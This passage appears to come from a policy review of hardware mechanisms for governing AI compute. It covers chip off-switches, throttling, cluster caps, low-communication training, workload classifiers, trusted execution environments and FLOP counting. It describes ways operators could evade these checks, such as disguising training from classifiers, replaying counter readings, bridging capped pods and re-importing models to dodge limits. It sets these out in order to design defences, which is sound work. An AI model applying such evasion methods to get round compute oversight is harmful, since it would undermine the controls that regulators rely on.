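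Ansari compares the scattered blocks with flexHEG, which puts the enforcing processor inside one protected casing. A single casing is easier to strengthen, but one successful attack opens it. The blocks share no casing, but an attacker has to defeat many of them. Ansari also thinks a state is more likely to tamper with the design or the factory than to alter chips one by one, because a single hidden change would affect an entire production run. Redundancy does little to prevent this, so Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

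### Whether 40,000 transistors are enough

Petrie's size estimate starts from a published circuit that checks signatures with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, this comes to 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari objects that this budget "appears tight" once a designer adds protection against side-channel attacks, in which someone measures a circuit's power use or electromagnetic emissions to learn what it is computing. The block also needs protection against deliberately induced faults. Smartcards and payment terminals face similar attacks, and Ansari notes that their defences require extra area, power and design effort.

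The numbers support Ansari on the size of a block. Petrie's figure, minus the signature circuit, leaves about 4,000 transistors for the nonce generator, the allowance counter and the essential logic, as well as the fault detectors and duplicate counters that Petrie recommends in the same paper.

But side-channel protection matters less here than in a payment card, which contains a secret key that a thief could steal. Petrie's main block contains only a public key, though the variants that store secrets do need the protection. The chip also has room for larger blocks. If protection made each block five times as big, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 would take up 0.25%. So the objection weakens the estimate but doesn't rule out the design. It is less certain whether such blocks would work in practice, because the design exists only on paper. Ansari classes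 off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

RAND's 1% fallback is gentler than a complete stop, since a hospital whose licences failed to arrive could still run a small model slowly while it sorted out the problem. But rule-breakers could also use the allowance if they had enough chips. A million expired chips at 1% can do as much arithmetic as 10,000 chips at full speed. If someone could coordinate them all, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation.

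Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to slow AI with little effect on other programs. They simulated an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, running the main calculations of large language models, and restricted parts of its memory system. One part was the L2 cache, an on-chip store for data the processor will soon need again. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size caused an 80% slowdown when the model read a prompt, but almost none when it wrote its answer. Making the cache respond more slowly did the reverse, slowing writing by 80% and reading only a little. A throttle for chatbots would therefore need at least two controls to slow both stages.

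The same restrictions had much less effect on most of six other programs, drawn from scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program. The memory controls would also need little hardware, fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits. In the simulations, the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

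Ma and Forzani simulated only inference, so their results don't show that the method would restrain frontier training. A smaller cache might also slow training, which resembles prompt reading in that the chip processes many pieces of text at once, but this needs testing. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip, which is the problem Petrie's blocks address. The two designs could work together, since Ma and Forzani suggest using a cryptographic check like Petrie's to trigger the throttle.

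An 80% slowdown is also much weaker than RAND's 99%. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that normally needs 29 days on 10,000 chips would take about five months at an 80% slowdown, and an owner with 50,000 slowed chips could still finish in roughly a month. At a 99% slowdown, the original cluster would need about eight years. A mild throttle could allow time to investigate a suspicious system, but someone determined to train a forbidden model could wait or add chips.

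### Billions of licences a day

Petrie's example assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which makes 2 billion licences a day. The paper's five-year total of 36 trillion would instead require 10,000 blocks per chip, or 20 billion licences a day.

| Scheme, for one million chips | Signatures per week | What the chips must send |
|---|---|---|
| Global authorization with three signatories | 3 | Nothing |
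| Firmware licences of 10¹⁵ cycles | About 1 million | Nothing routinely, unless the regulator wants proof of use |
| Embedded off-switch, 1,000 blocks per chip | 14 billion | A nonce for each licence |
| Embedded off-switch, 10,000 blocks per chip | 140 billion | A nonce for each licence |

Very little of this traffic is needed to refuse one chip or one owner, since the firmware design can do that with a million signatures a week. The other billions of signatures make the scheme harder to tamper with, because every block needs its own licence, and keep the licences fresh, because the blocks renew twice a day and accept only licences that contain their latest nonce. An owner therefore cannot store up old permissions for use during a pause, as they could under a global scheme with a simple week counter. Regular requests also let the authorizer ask for evidence of how the owner has used the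 chips.

The volume looks manageable, since two billion licences a day is about 23,000 a second, which a modest group of servers could sign. At 64 bytes per signature, each chip would receive about 128 kilobytes a day. A chip could also combine its blocks' nonces into one digest, so that the authorizer would sign once per chip, reducing the total to 2 million signatures a day. Each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its nonce was part of the digest, which would use more of a transistor budget that Ansari already considers tight.

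Owners may worry more about outgoing messages. Petrie estimates that each request would carry about 10 kilobytes, and notes that operators of data centres with no outside connection might fear that someone could hide secrets in the requests. If 10,000 chips each sent two requests a day, leaking the largest Llama 3 model, which is 810 gigabytes, would take about 11 years. But a single request could easily hold a password or an encryption key.

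The constant signing also exposes the authorizer's private key. An authorizer that answers thousands of requests a second needs its key in machines that sign automatically, while the signatories of a global permission could keep their keys in vaults and take them out once a week, with people watching. An intruder who controlled the signing machines could license any chip whose nonces they received, even without copying the key. Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, but a scheme with one signature for all chips cannot divide its keys this way.

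## Limits on cluster size and interconnect speed

A cluster cap restricts only how many chips can work together at high speed, so hospitals, universities and most businesses could keep using chips as they do now. The cap also needs no regular permission, so a missed signature or a broken connection can't shut chips down. But it depends on large training runs needing fast links among all their chips, and researchers are steadily reducing that need.

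### The Fixed Set

RAND's working paper on offline licensing also proposed a simple cap called the "Fixed Set". The manufacturer would group chips into a pod, with full-speed links inside it and a slow link to everything outside. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip may connect only to the others in its pod, and a hardware root of trust protects the arrangement. Chips disable themselves if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip.

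If membership is fixed, the owner needs a secure way to replace chips that fail, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem. They also describe an "adjustable cap", in which each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and limits the number of chips it can exchange data with. A regulator could raise or lower the limit later, but an attacker could try to forge the message that raises it.

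Limiting how many other chips each chip can communicate with doesn't by itself limit the size of the cluster. In a ring of a million chips, each chip needs only two connections, and rings are a standard way to average updates. An effective cap therefore has to cover the whole network, which is hard to monitor from a single component. A switch or network card can detect only the devices plugged directly into it. Cluster management software records the whole layout, but the owner could tamper with that software.

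### Where the 1 GB/s figure comes from

Descriptions of this idea often set the limit on the outside link at 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s). The figure comes from a request for comment that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included in its export rules of October 2023. BIS wanted technical ways to prevent chips from training large models with dangerous capabilities, and said it could exempt chips with such limits from some of the controls. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could not communicate with anything outside the product at more than 1 GB/s "in at least one of the input or output direction".

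The 1 GB/s figure is genuine, but BIS offered it as an illustration in a question to the public, not as a rule. The limit also covers the whole product, so if 256 chips shared it equally, each would have about 4 megabytes per second. Ansari describes the proposal as restricting "inter-chip communication" outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s, which a reader could take as a limit for each chip, allowing 256 times as much in total. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the same page of the rules for the idea of making data centres use slow cables, but BIS was asking about limits built into the product, perhaps with tamperproof keys that the devices would use to identify one another.

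Limiting a pod's bandwidth in one direction could be enough to hinder joint training, because pods that train a model together must both send their own updates and receive the other pods' updates. If only the outgoing link were slow, a pod could still load data and finished models quickly.

Other US rules have used different measures. According to Ansari, a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB/s. In January, BIS (2026) moved to case-by-case review of some chip exports to China and Macau, and defined the eligible chips by processing performance and memory bandwidth. Ansari found no quantitative study of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other large-scale computing.

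### Giving decryption keys only to approved chips

Encryption could enforce a cap without any physical change to the cables. Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure for flexHEG, their protected processor that monitors an AI chip:

1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. The processor attached to each chip reads this plan and lists the recipients of its chip's data.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission to send to them. The authority can approve the list, supply the recipients' public keys, and set limits on bandwidth or time.
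4. The processor generates a random session key, which will encrypt everything its chip sends.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. Each recipient recovers the session key with its own private key, can check that the sender has approval, and starts decrypting the incoming data.

An owner could plug an unapproved chip into the network, but it would receive only scrambled data. Because the owner has to declare the whole plan first, the authority could reject a large ring even if each chip in it connected to only two others. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which the processors look up public keys in a stored table. That version protects the data without requiring anyone's permission, so it would cap the cluster only if the processors also enforced a size limit.

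The computing cost seems modest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, and an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second. For all its NVLink traffic:

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3% of the chip's computing power

The same method gives about 11% for traffic to the chip's own memory and 0.5% for the slower connection towards the wider network. (The formula printed for the slower connection repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the correct 128 GB/s does give 0.5%.)

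These percentages depend on the ratio of link speed to arithmetic speed. Own Your Mind's *Training Without a Data Centre* gives 1,800 GB/s for links inside current data centres, twice the H100's NVLink speed. The overhead for such a link would stay near 3% if the chip's arithmetic were also twice as fast. Dedicated circuits could do all of this work instead, and the H100 already has them for its slower connection. O'Gara and colleagues expect that later chips may need them on the fast links too, because customers want to protect their models from theft. A regulator might then be able to use circuits that chipmakers had added for commercial reasons.

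An attacker can get around a cap without breaking the lock on every chip, which isn't true of licences. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised chips could act as bridges, carrying averaged updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The 200,000 H100s in the LessWrong estimate of a frontier run would fill 782 pods of 256, so an attacker might need to compromise only one chip in each pod. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, all of a sender's recipients also share a session key, so an attacker who extracts the key from one recipient can read that sender's data and imitate the sender. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign their traffic with their private keys to expose imitations.

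### The cost of a slow link

Suppose several pods train copies of a model with 100 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, each pod's update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes 0.22 seconds at 900 GB/s and 200 seconds at 1 GB/s. If each training step takes 10 seconds of computing, the transfers add this much time:

| How often pods share updates | Added time at 900 GB/s | Added time at 1 GB/s |
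|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2% | 2,000% |
| Every 100 steps | 0.02% | 20% |
| Every 500 steps | 0.004% | 4% |

With sharing at every step, the slow link makes training about 21 times slower. With sharing every 500 steps, the delay almost disappears.

The example assumes that each pod sends its update once and receives the combined result at the same time. It treats the fast connection as a single chip's NVLink, although a real pod would use many links at once. It also assumes that computing stops during each transfer and that nobody compresses the updates, so a skilled developer could do better than the table shows. But the table omits the main drawback of training this way, which is that sharing updates less often can harm the model.

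### Training with less communication

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adapts an older technique for training one model on many phones without collecting their data. Each pod starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains on its own share of the data for perhaps 500 steps. By then the M pods have M different sets of parameters, θ₁ to θ_M. They calculate the average change:

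Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

DiLoCo uses Δ as the direction for one larger step and adds some of the momentum from earlier rounds. This gives a better model than subtracting Δ from θ, which would just average the copies. All the pods then continue from the new parameters.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows if the pods wait longer. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift apart, so their average change becomes a poorer substitute for the change that closely synchronized training would produce.

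Adding pods also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six. This is a long extrapolation, however, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* cites research in which DiLoCo matched or beat standard training with the same amount of computation.

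DeepSeek's V3 gives a rough idea of how much a cap might slow a real developer. It was trained on 2,048 chips, which would have filled eight pods of 256. Epoch AI's figures imply about 235,000 training steps, or 21 seconds per step over the 56-day run. Sending uncompressed updates for its 671 billion parameters at 1 GB/s would take 22 minutes, so exchanges every 500 steps would add 13% to the training time. With the 1.5-fold penalty for eight groups as well, the run would take about 95 days, which is a real delay but wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek.

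Compression would reduce the delay. Developers can send each number in 4 bits instead of 16 or 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into pieces and exchanges them at different times while training continues. According to Epoch AI, this variant with 4-bit updates needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training split between sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues see this result as a reason to doubt that Fixed Sets will be useful for long.

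### How far the experiments have got

Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, ran an early large demonstration in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Contributors trained independently for about 38 minutes (100 steps), then spent 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates, so communication took about 16% of the time. Ten billion 8-bit updates come to 10 gigabytes, which implies a rate of about 0.024 GB/s in each direction, roughly a fortieth of the BIS figure. Epoch AI estimates that the model performed about as well as a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used similar computation.

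Epoch AI's December 2025 survey also lists an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience from Nous Research. Pluralis divided its model among computers, so no participant had to hold all of it, and compressed the data passing between them by up to 100 times. At the time of the survey, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model. Own Your Mind, a less authoritative source, reports that a group on the Bittensor network has since trained a model of that size over ordinary internet connections.

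Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1, the Pluralis model and Consilience were trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network it found ran at about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data centre. Internet-based training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates it would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that it will do so this decade, because the organisers will struggle to gather enough chips.

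The thousandfold gap is therefore weak evidence that a cluster cap would work. Volunteers lack chips, and their home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second, less than a hundredth of 1 GB/s. A large company with capped pods would have plenty of chips and a much faster link. Epoch AI calculates that, even with bandwidth like INTELLECT-1's, a training run could use up to about 250 times INTELLECT-1's computation if it sent 4-bit updates, sent only a quarter of the changes, and better overlapped computing with communication. A run of that size would use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Nobody has shown that all these techniques work together at that scale.

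Large companies also have a reason to develop such methods, because the largest clusters need more power than one site can supply. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers have trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. These companies can pay for dedicated fibre links that run far faster than 1 GB/s, so they don't yet need all the bandwidth-saving techniques that the internet projects use.

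Google's version is designed to keep training going when hardware fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes dividing the chips into independent groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, combines them and sends back the result. A failed group catches up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, 16 groups kept 86% of the computing time productive, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink and regrow around failures. The actual training experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, and the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. A company that adopted this method for reliability would have done much of the work needed to get around a cap, though that wasn't Google's aim.

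### What a cap leaves alone

Even a perfect cap limits the speed of training, not the total computation. One pod of 256 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three years. Faster chips would shorten this time, and the pod could still stay within its cap. An owner could also train a different model in each of a hundred pods, or use one pod to refine a model that someone else had trained.

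Inference would be mostly unaffected. A pod of 256 H100s can hold about 25 copies of the largest Llama 3 model, all using full-speed links inside the pod. Questions and answers need very little bandwidth. At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 1 GB/s could carry 250 million tokens per second. A large team of AI agents exchanging messages and code could therefore spread across thousands of pods fairly easily. If the danger came from many copies of an existing model working together, a cluster cap would do little to slow them.

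A cap on interconnect speed would delay reinforcement learning, but much less than ordinary training with updates at every step. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. The attempts are inference, and separate computers can make them using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. The cap would still cause some delay because every new version has to reach those computers. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers to train a 32-billion-parameter model further in this way. The computers making attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model.

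### Making a cap harder to get around

Caps that only delay a frontier run could still be useful to a government trying to gain time. If the 1.5-fold penalty for every eightfold increase in groups continued to hold, a run divided among 782 pods would need about 3.7 times as much computation. A three-month run would then take 11 months on the same chips, or the developer would have to buy several times as many. But the penalty comes from experiments with at most a few groups, and Google's results suggest that better methods could reduce it.

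Smaller pods would also limit the size of the model each pod could train. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. A pod of 256 H100s could therefore train a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters, but a pod of eight could train one of only about 40 billion. Anyone training a larger model would have to split it between pods, which requires far more frequent communication than DiLoCo, although Pluralis has shown one way to do it with small models. However, eight H100s couldn't hold the largest Llama 3 model at 2 bytes per parameter, so a limit of eight would start to interfere with inference.

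An outside link slower than the one in BIS's example looks more promising. In the 100-billion-parameter example, exchanging updates every 500 steps would double the training time if the link ran at 0.04 GB/s, or at 0.01 GB/s if the pods sent 4-bit updates. Loading the largest Llama 3 model at 0.01 GB/s would take almost a day. If the limit applied only to outgoing data, as BIS's wording allows, owners could load models quickly and still send out 2.5 million tokens of text per second. The limit would hamper services that produce video and scientific simulations that run across several pods. Developers could also respond by exchanging updates less often, which would lower the model's quality somewhat further.

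Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend using Fixed Sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation. Usage reports from all of an owner's pods could reveal that hundreds of them had run at full load for months, even if each stayed within its cap. Network traffic records might then show whether they had been working together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes that a verifier capture, hash and timestamp all traffic through a data centre's external connection, so that the owner can later be asked to account for it. This could help expose a run spread over several sites. Pods in the same building could exchange updates without using that connection, so the verifier would also need to record the traffic leaving each pod.

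## Reporting and proving what chips compute

A regulator that collects usage reports will also want to know what the chips computed and whether the reports are true. With a report, the operator states what its chips did, and someone has to trust or audit the statement. With an attestation, the hardware signs evidence of what it did, using a key that the operator cannot copy. With enforcement, the hardware runs only if a required condition is met.

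Suppose a company states that it trained a model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The revoked 2023 US executive order required developers to tell the government about any model above that level, as O'Gara and colleagues note. The company's report might be a table of chips and hours. An attestation would be a certificate, signed by protected hardware next to the chips, confirming that the total was below the limit. Enforcement would stop the run when it reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

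### Cloud records and performance counters

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, found that these companies already record which chips each customer has and for how long, for billing. The companies also monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their equipment working, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

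Billing records alone give an upper limit on training. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a year could perform at most:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Lower-precision arithmetic might double this, but the customer would still be below 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regulator could rule out a run of that size without examining the work. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, 38,000 would be enough. A regulator who investigated only customers with at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss some such runs.

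A customer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees a large total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate how fast each customer is computing as well as how much. A developer that owns its data centre is harder to check, because no outside company keeps the records. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing for inference while using the whole data centre for one training run.

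Performance counters inside the chips offer more exact figures. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links. But these counters exist to help engineers find faults and slow code, and firmware interfaces give access to them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator controls the software that reads the counters. The operator could invent the readings, or record them during a permitted job and replay them during a forbidden one. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest way to meter chips but the weakest against a determined opponent, and suitable mainly for domestic rules where companies cooperate.

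### What the 95% figure measured

A regulator who doubts an operator's description of a job could try to recognise training by its physical effects. Training and inference both run the model forward, but training also has a backward stage that computes corrections to the parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward stage. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

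Policy papers often cite 95% accuracy for software that does this. Heim and colleagues describe the figure as accuracy "at distinguishing AI workloads", and Ansari describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training. It comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which addressed a different problem.

Their data came from an MIT computing cluster that used Nvidia's V100, a much older chip than the H100. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers ran ten types of neural network in 26 variants and labelled the 3,430 resulting jobs by hand. All of the jobs were AI training, so the classifier only had to identify which network was training, for example whether an image model was the 16-layer or the 19-layer version of the same design. It never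 had to tell training from inference or from a weather simulation.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Many jobs used several chips, which gave 19,481 separate recordings, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided these at random between training and test sets, so recordings from one job could have been in both. But regulators would need to tell training jobs from all other jobs, which could well be easier than telling 26 similar networks apart. The 95% figure doesn't measure how well they would do at that task, and they wouldn't necessarily do worse. Nobody in the experiment was trying to disguise a job, though, and an operator who wanted to evade a rule would have good reason to.

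### Tests with disguised training

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and took nine standard readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them, ending with 20 families of disguise.

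The final classifier was right 98.2% of the time. To simulate an operator using a new kind of disguise, Rahman and Tajdari also removed one family of disguises at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier. When the designer had studied the previous version, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised runs. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips, partly because the traffic between chips is hard to hide. This is encouraging because frontier training always needs many chips, but the largest machine tested had only eight.

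These results assume the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need a protected path from the sensors to the monitoring program, signatures that include a nonce so that old readings can't be reused, and secure boot for the monitoring program. Without these protections, an operator could defeat the classifier by sending it false readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current in one H200's power cables with a clamp-on probe instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the model's parameters.

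They then tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each one after leaving it out of the training data. The classifier caught at least 99% of the runs for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip raised the fourth figure to at least 98%, but that result deserves some caution because they designed the rule with this disguise in mind. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so an operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to train at the original speed. The probe requires work from an inspector, who has to attach it and probably has to watch it continuously.

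False alarms are a serious practical problem for all these methods. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips running only inference would have about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. A regulator could ignore scattered alarms and investigate only when thousands of linked chips were flagged together for days. But an unusual inference program running on every chip might be mislabelled on all of them.

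Heim and colleagues recommend asking customers to declare what they are running, and following up only when the classifier's result contradicts the declaration or is inconclusive. A customer may not want to reveal the real job during a follow-up. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the customer could instead demonstrate the classifier's error with a small, harmless program that causes the same false alarm.

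### Trusted execution environments

Classifiers can at best identify what kind of work a chip is doing. To prove which program it ran, an operator needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected processor mode that isolates a program and its data from everyone else with access to the machine, including its owner. At the start, the hardware signs a hash of the software it has loaded. An outsider who knows the hash of an approved program can check that the machine loaded that program and nothing else. Chipmakers sell TEEs as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who want to process private data on rented machines.

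Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are adapting it to record how a developer trained a model. The hardware signs a record of the first software loaded, together with a temporary key. That key signs all the code and data the developer loads afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

Papers on AI governance often describe this feature as it worked on early H100s, where it protected one chip at a time. Current products do much better:

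| Nvidia hardware | Chips in one protected system | Encrypted NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1, or 8 in a later mode | Not in the 8-chip mode |
| HGX B200, HGX B300 | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, plus 36 CPUs | Yes |

Nvidia quickly extended protected computing beyond single chips. In August 2025, release notes from Nvidia (2025) listed the B200 for single-chip use only, but later release notes include several chips together. Nvidia now says that up to eight B200s or B300s can be used together, and that protected inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed. VentureBeat describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first system to protect a whole rack, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it has entered production.

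A frontier cluster of 100,000 chips would still fill about 1,400 of these racks. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, told a conference in June that the company has a method for linking several machines. They also described open problems in treating dozens of chips, processors and switches as one trusted system. For example, the evidence must show that the chip responding to an auditor's query is the one doing the work, not a genuine chip elsewhere responding in its place.

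Even perfect attestation wouldn't reveal a run the developer performed outside the TEE. Petrie and Aarne also warn that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in TEEs and that, when they wrote in 2025, Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They think TEEs may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a large company would struggle to hide a major tampering effort from its own staff and inspectors, but a treaty between rival states needs stronger evidence.

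### FlexHEG and the declared compute graph

FlexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne propose for that purpose, monitors the AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor", so it doesn't rely on the chip's own reports. This processor is small enough for its designers to publish the whole design, and rival governments could compare random samples with the published version. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. In one version, the signing key depends on the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall, so cutting through the wall destroys the key and the device can no longer sign evidence.

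In the strongest arrangement, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for this processor, because the card already handles traffic between machines, can read the chip's memory, and is easier to replace than the chip. But NVLink traffic between neighbouring chips doesn't pass through the network card. Those chips would probably have to share one enclosure, or most of the data they exchange would bypass the guarantee processor.

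The developer declares each operation as the chip performs it, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, storing the result, or sending it to another chip. Together, the declarations form a compute graph, a record of how the chips produced every block of data. A developer could declare the whole graph in advance for a simple program, but not for models like DeepSeek's V3, where the text being processed determines which parts of the network are used.

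The guarantee processor doesn't have to believe the declarations. It repeats a random sample of the operations and compares its results with the chip's. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it could recheck one result in 192, and the operator couldn't predict which, the chance of catching at least one of *n* false results would be:

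1 − (1 − 1/192)ⁿ

That is 41% for 100 false results and 99.5% for 1,000. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip performs about 10 declared operations a second, so an operator who falsified all of them would produce 1,000 false results in less than two minutes.

Recomputation confirms only the work the developer has declared. A chip could spend half its time on declared work and the other half on something else. To detect this, the guarantee processor would need other evidence, such as timing, power use or the instructions sent to the chip. The processor also has to read the chip's real memory, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a skilled attacker might be able to feed it false data.

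The records quickly become large. At 10 operations per second and about 1 kilobyte per description, each chip produces 10 kilobytes of log per second. For 100,000 chips working on one job, this comes to 1 gigabyte per second, or nearly 8 petabytes over a 90-day run. No single guarantee processor could store the complete graph, but each could store its own chip's share, about 78 gigabytes. The processors would then have to check the graph jointly, perhaps each time the developer saves a copy of the model. The estimate depends on the guessed rate of operations, since a chip that performed 1,000 per second would produce 100 times as much data.

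### Counting FLOP across many chips

For a limit on total computation, the processors can use a much smaller record. Petrie and Aarne show that the simplest scheme fails because it can count the same computation twice. In that scheme, each chip attaches a running total to any data it sends, and the receiving chip adds that total to its own. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

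Their solution is to keep a separate count for every chip:

1. Each chip powers off and on at the start, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. The processor increases its own count as its chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches its whole list of session numbers and counts.
4. The receiving processor adds any session numbers that are new to it. For those it already has, it keeps the higher count.

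In the example, B returns the list "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A already has its own 2,000 recorded, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes. The total is a cautious estimate because it includes all computation that could have influenced the data, even unrelated work a chip did earlier in the same session.

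A developer could try to get around the count by training a model to just below the limit, copying it out, and bringing it back as if it were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processors record a hash of all incoming data. Either an auditor would have to confirm that data with that hash was legitimate, or evidence such as a public blockchain entry would have to show that it had existed for some months. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

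Delay is a weak protection if the aim is to prevent a dangerous model permanently, but a long delay could be enough for a temporary pause. The auditors' job also looks harder than it did in 2025. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors confirm that humans produced the training data, but developers now train on a lot of text written by other models.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The run uses 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer wants to prove that it stayed below 10²⁶.

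| Stage | What happens | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Each guarantee processor records its chip's operations (about 86 gigabytes) and the FLOP counts of all 20,000 chips (about 0.6 megabytes) | Nobody outside the data centre |
| Outside data | The processors hash the training data and match the hashes to a list signed by an auditor | The auditor, who inspected samples beforehand |
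| Signing | A processor adds up the counts and signs a certificate with the model's hash, the version of the rules and the words "below 10²⁶ FLOP" | The developer, who decides whether to show it |
| Checking | A regulator verifies the signature, confirms that it belongs to a genuine processor, and has inspectors look for damaged enclosures | The regulator, who sees only the certificate and the enclosures |

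The regulator learns that the training run took place and roughly when it ended, but the code, training data, parameters and exact number of FLOP stay secret. If anyone later trained the model further, its hash would change and the certificate would no longer match.

Faults would complicate the record because restarts could add entries to the list. If this run failed as often for its size and length as Meta's Llama 3 run did, it would stop about 1,080 times. If every restart gave all the chips new session numbers, the list would grow to more than 21 million entries, or about 600 megabytes. The processors could avoid this by replacing the old entries with a single total whenever the developer saved the model, but they would then have to avoid counting anything from the earlier sessions twice.

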